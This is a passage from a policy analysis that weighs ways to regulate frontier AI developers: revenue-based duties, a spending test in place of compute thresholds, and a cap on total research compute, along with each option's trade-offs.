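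*Regulating by size or spending* follows from the performance effect. If the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first, a rule based on company size or spending will keep covering them however efficient training becomes. California and New York already place the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But those duties apply only to developers that also have a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the revenue tests narrow the rules and don't extend them to companies whose more efficient models fall below that threshold.

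A regulator could instead replace the compute threshold with a spending test. If the threshold were $100 million a year on research compute, for instance, both MiniMax and Z.ai would have been covered in the periods for which they published figures, whatever the size of their models. Auditors know how to check bills, and a company couldn't escape the rule by finding a better optimiser. The test would still miss a start-up that distils a strong model for a few million dollars, and it would burden a large company whose research has nothing to do with dangerous abilities. Spending is therefore a better test for deciding who must report their research and test new models than for finding every model that reproduces an existing ability.

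*A cap on total research compute*, unlike the other remedies, is meant to slow the fall in compute requirements. It would limit experiments as well as final runs, so the regulator would need a complete account of each company's chips, including rented ones. Barnett's catalogue suggests that a loose cap would achieve little and that a strict one would also restrict medical and scientific projects. A cap would probably do most to delay methods that developers can prove only in large runs, including some that could suddenly bring the compute needed for an ability below a threshold. But a cap in one country wouldn't stop researchers elsewhere from finding and publishing those methods.
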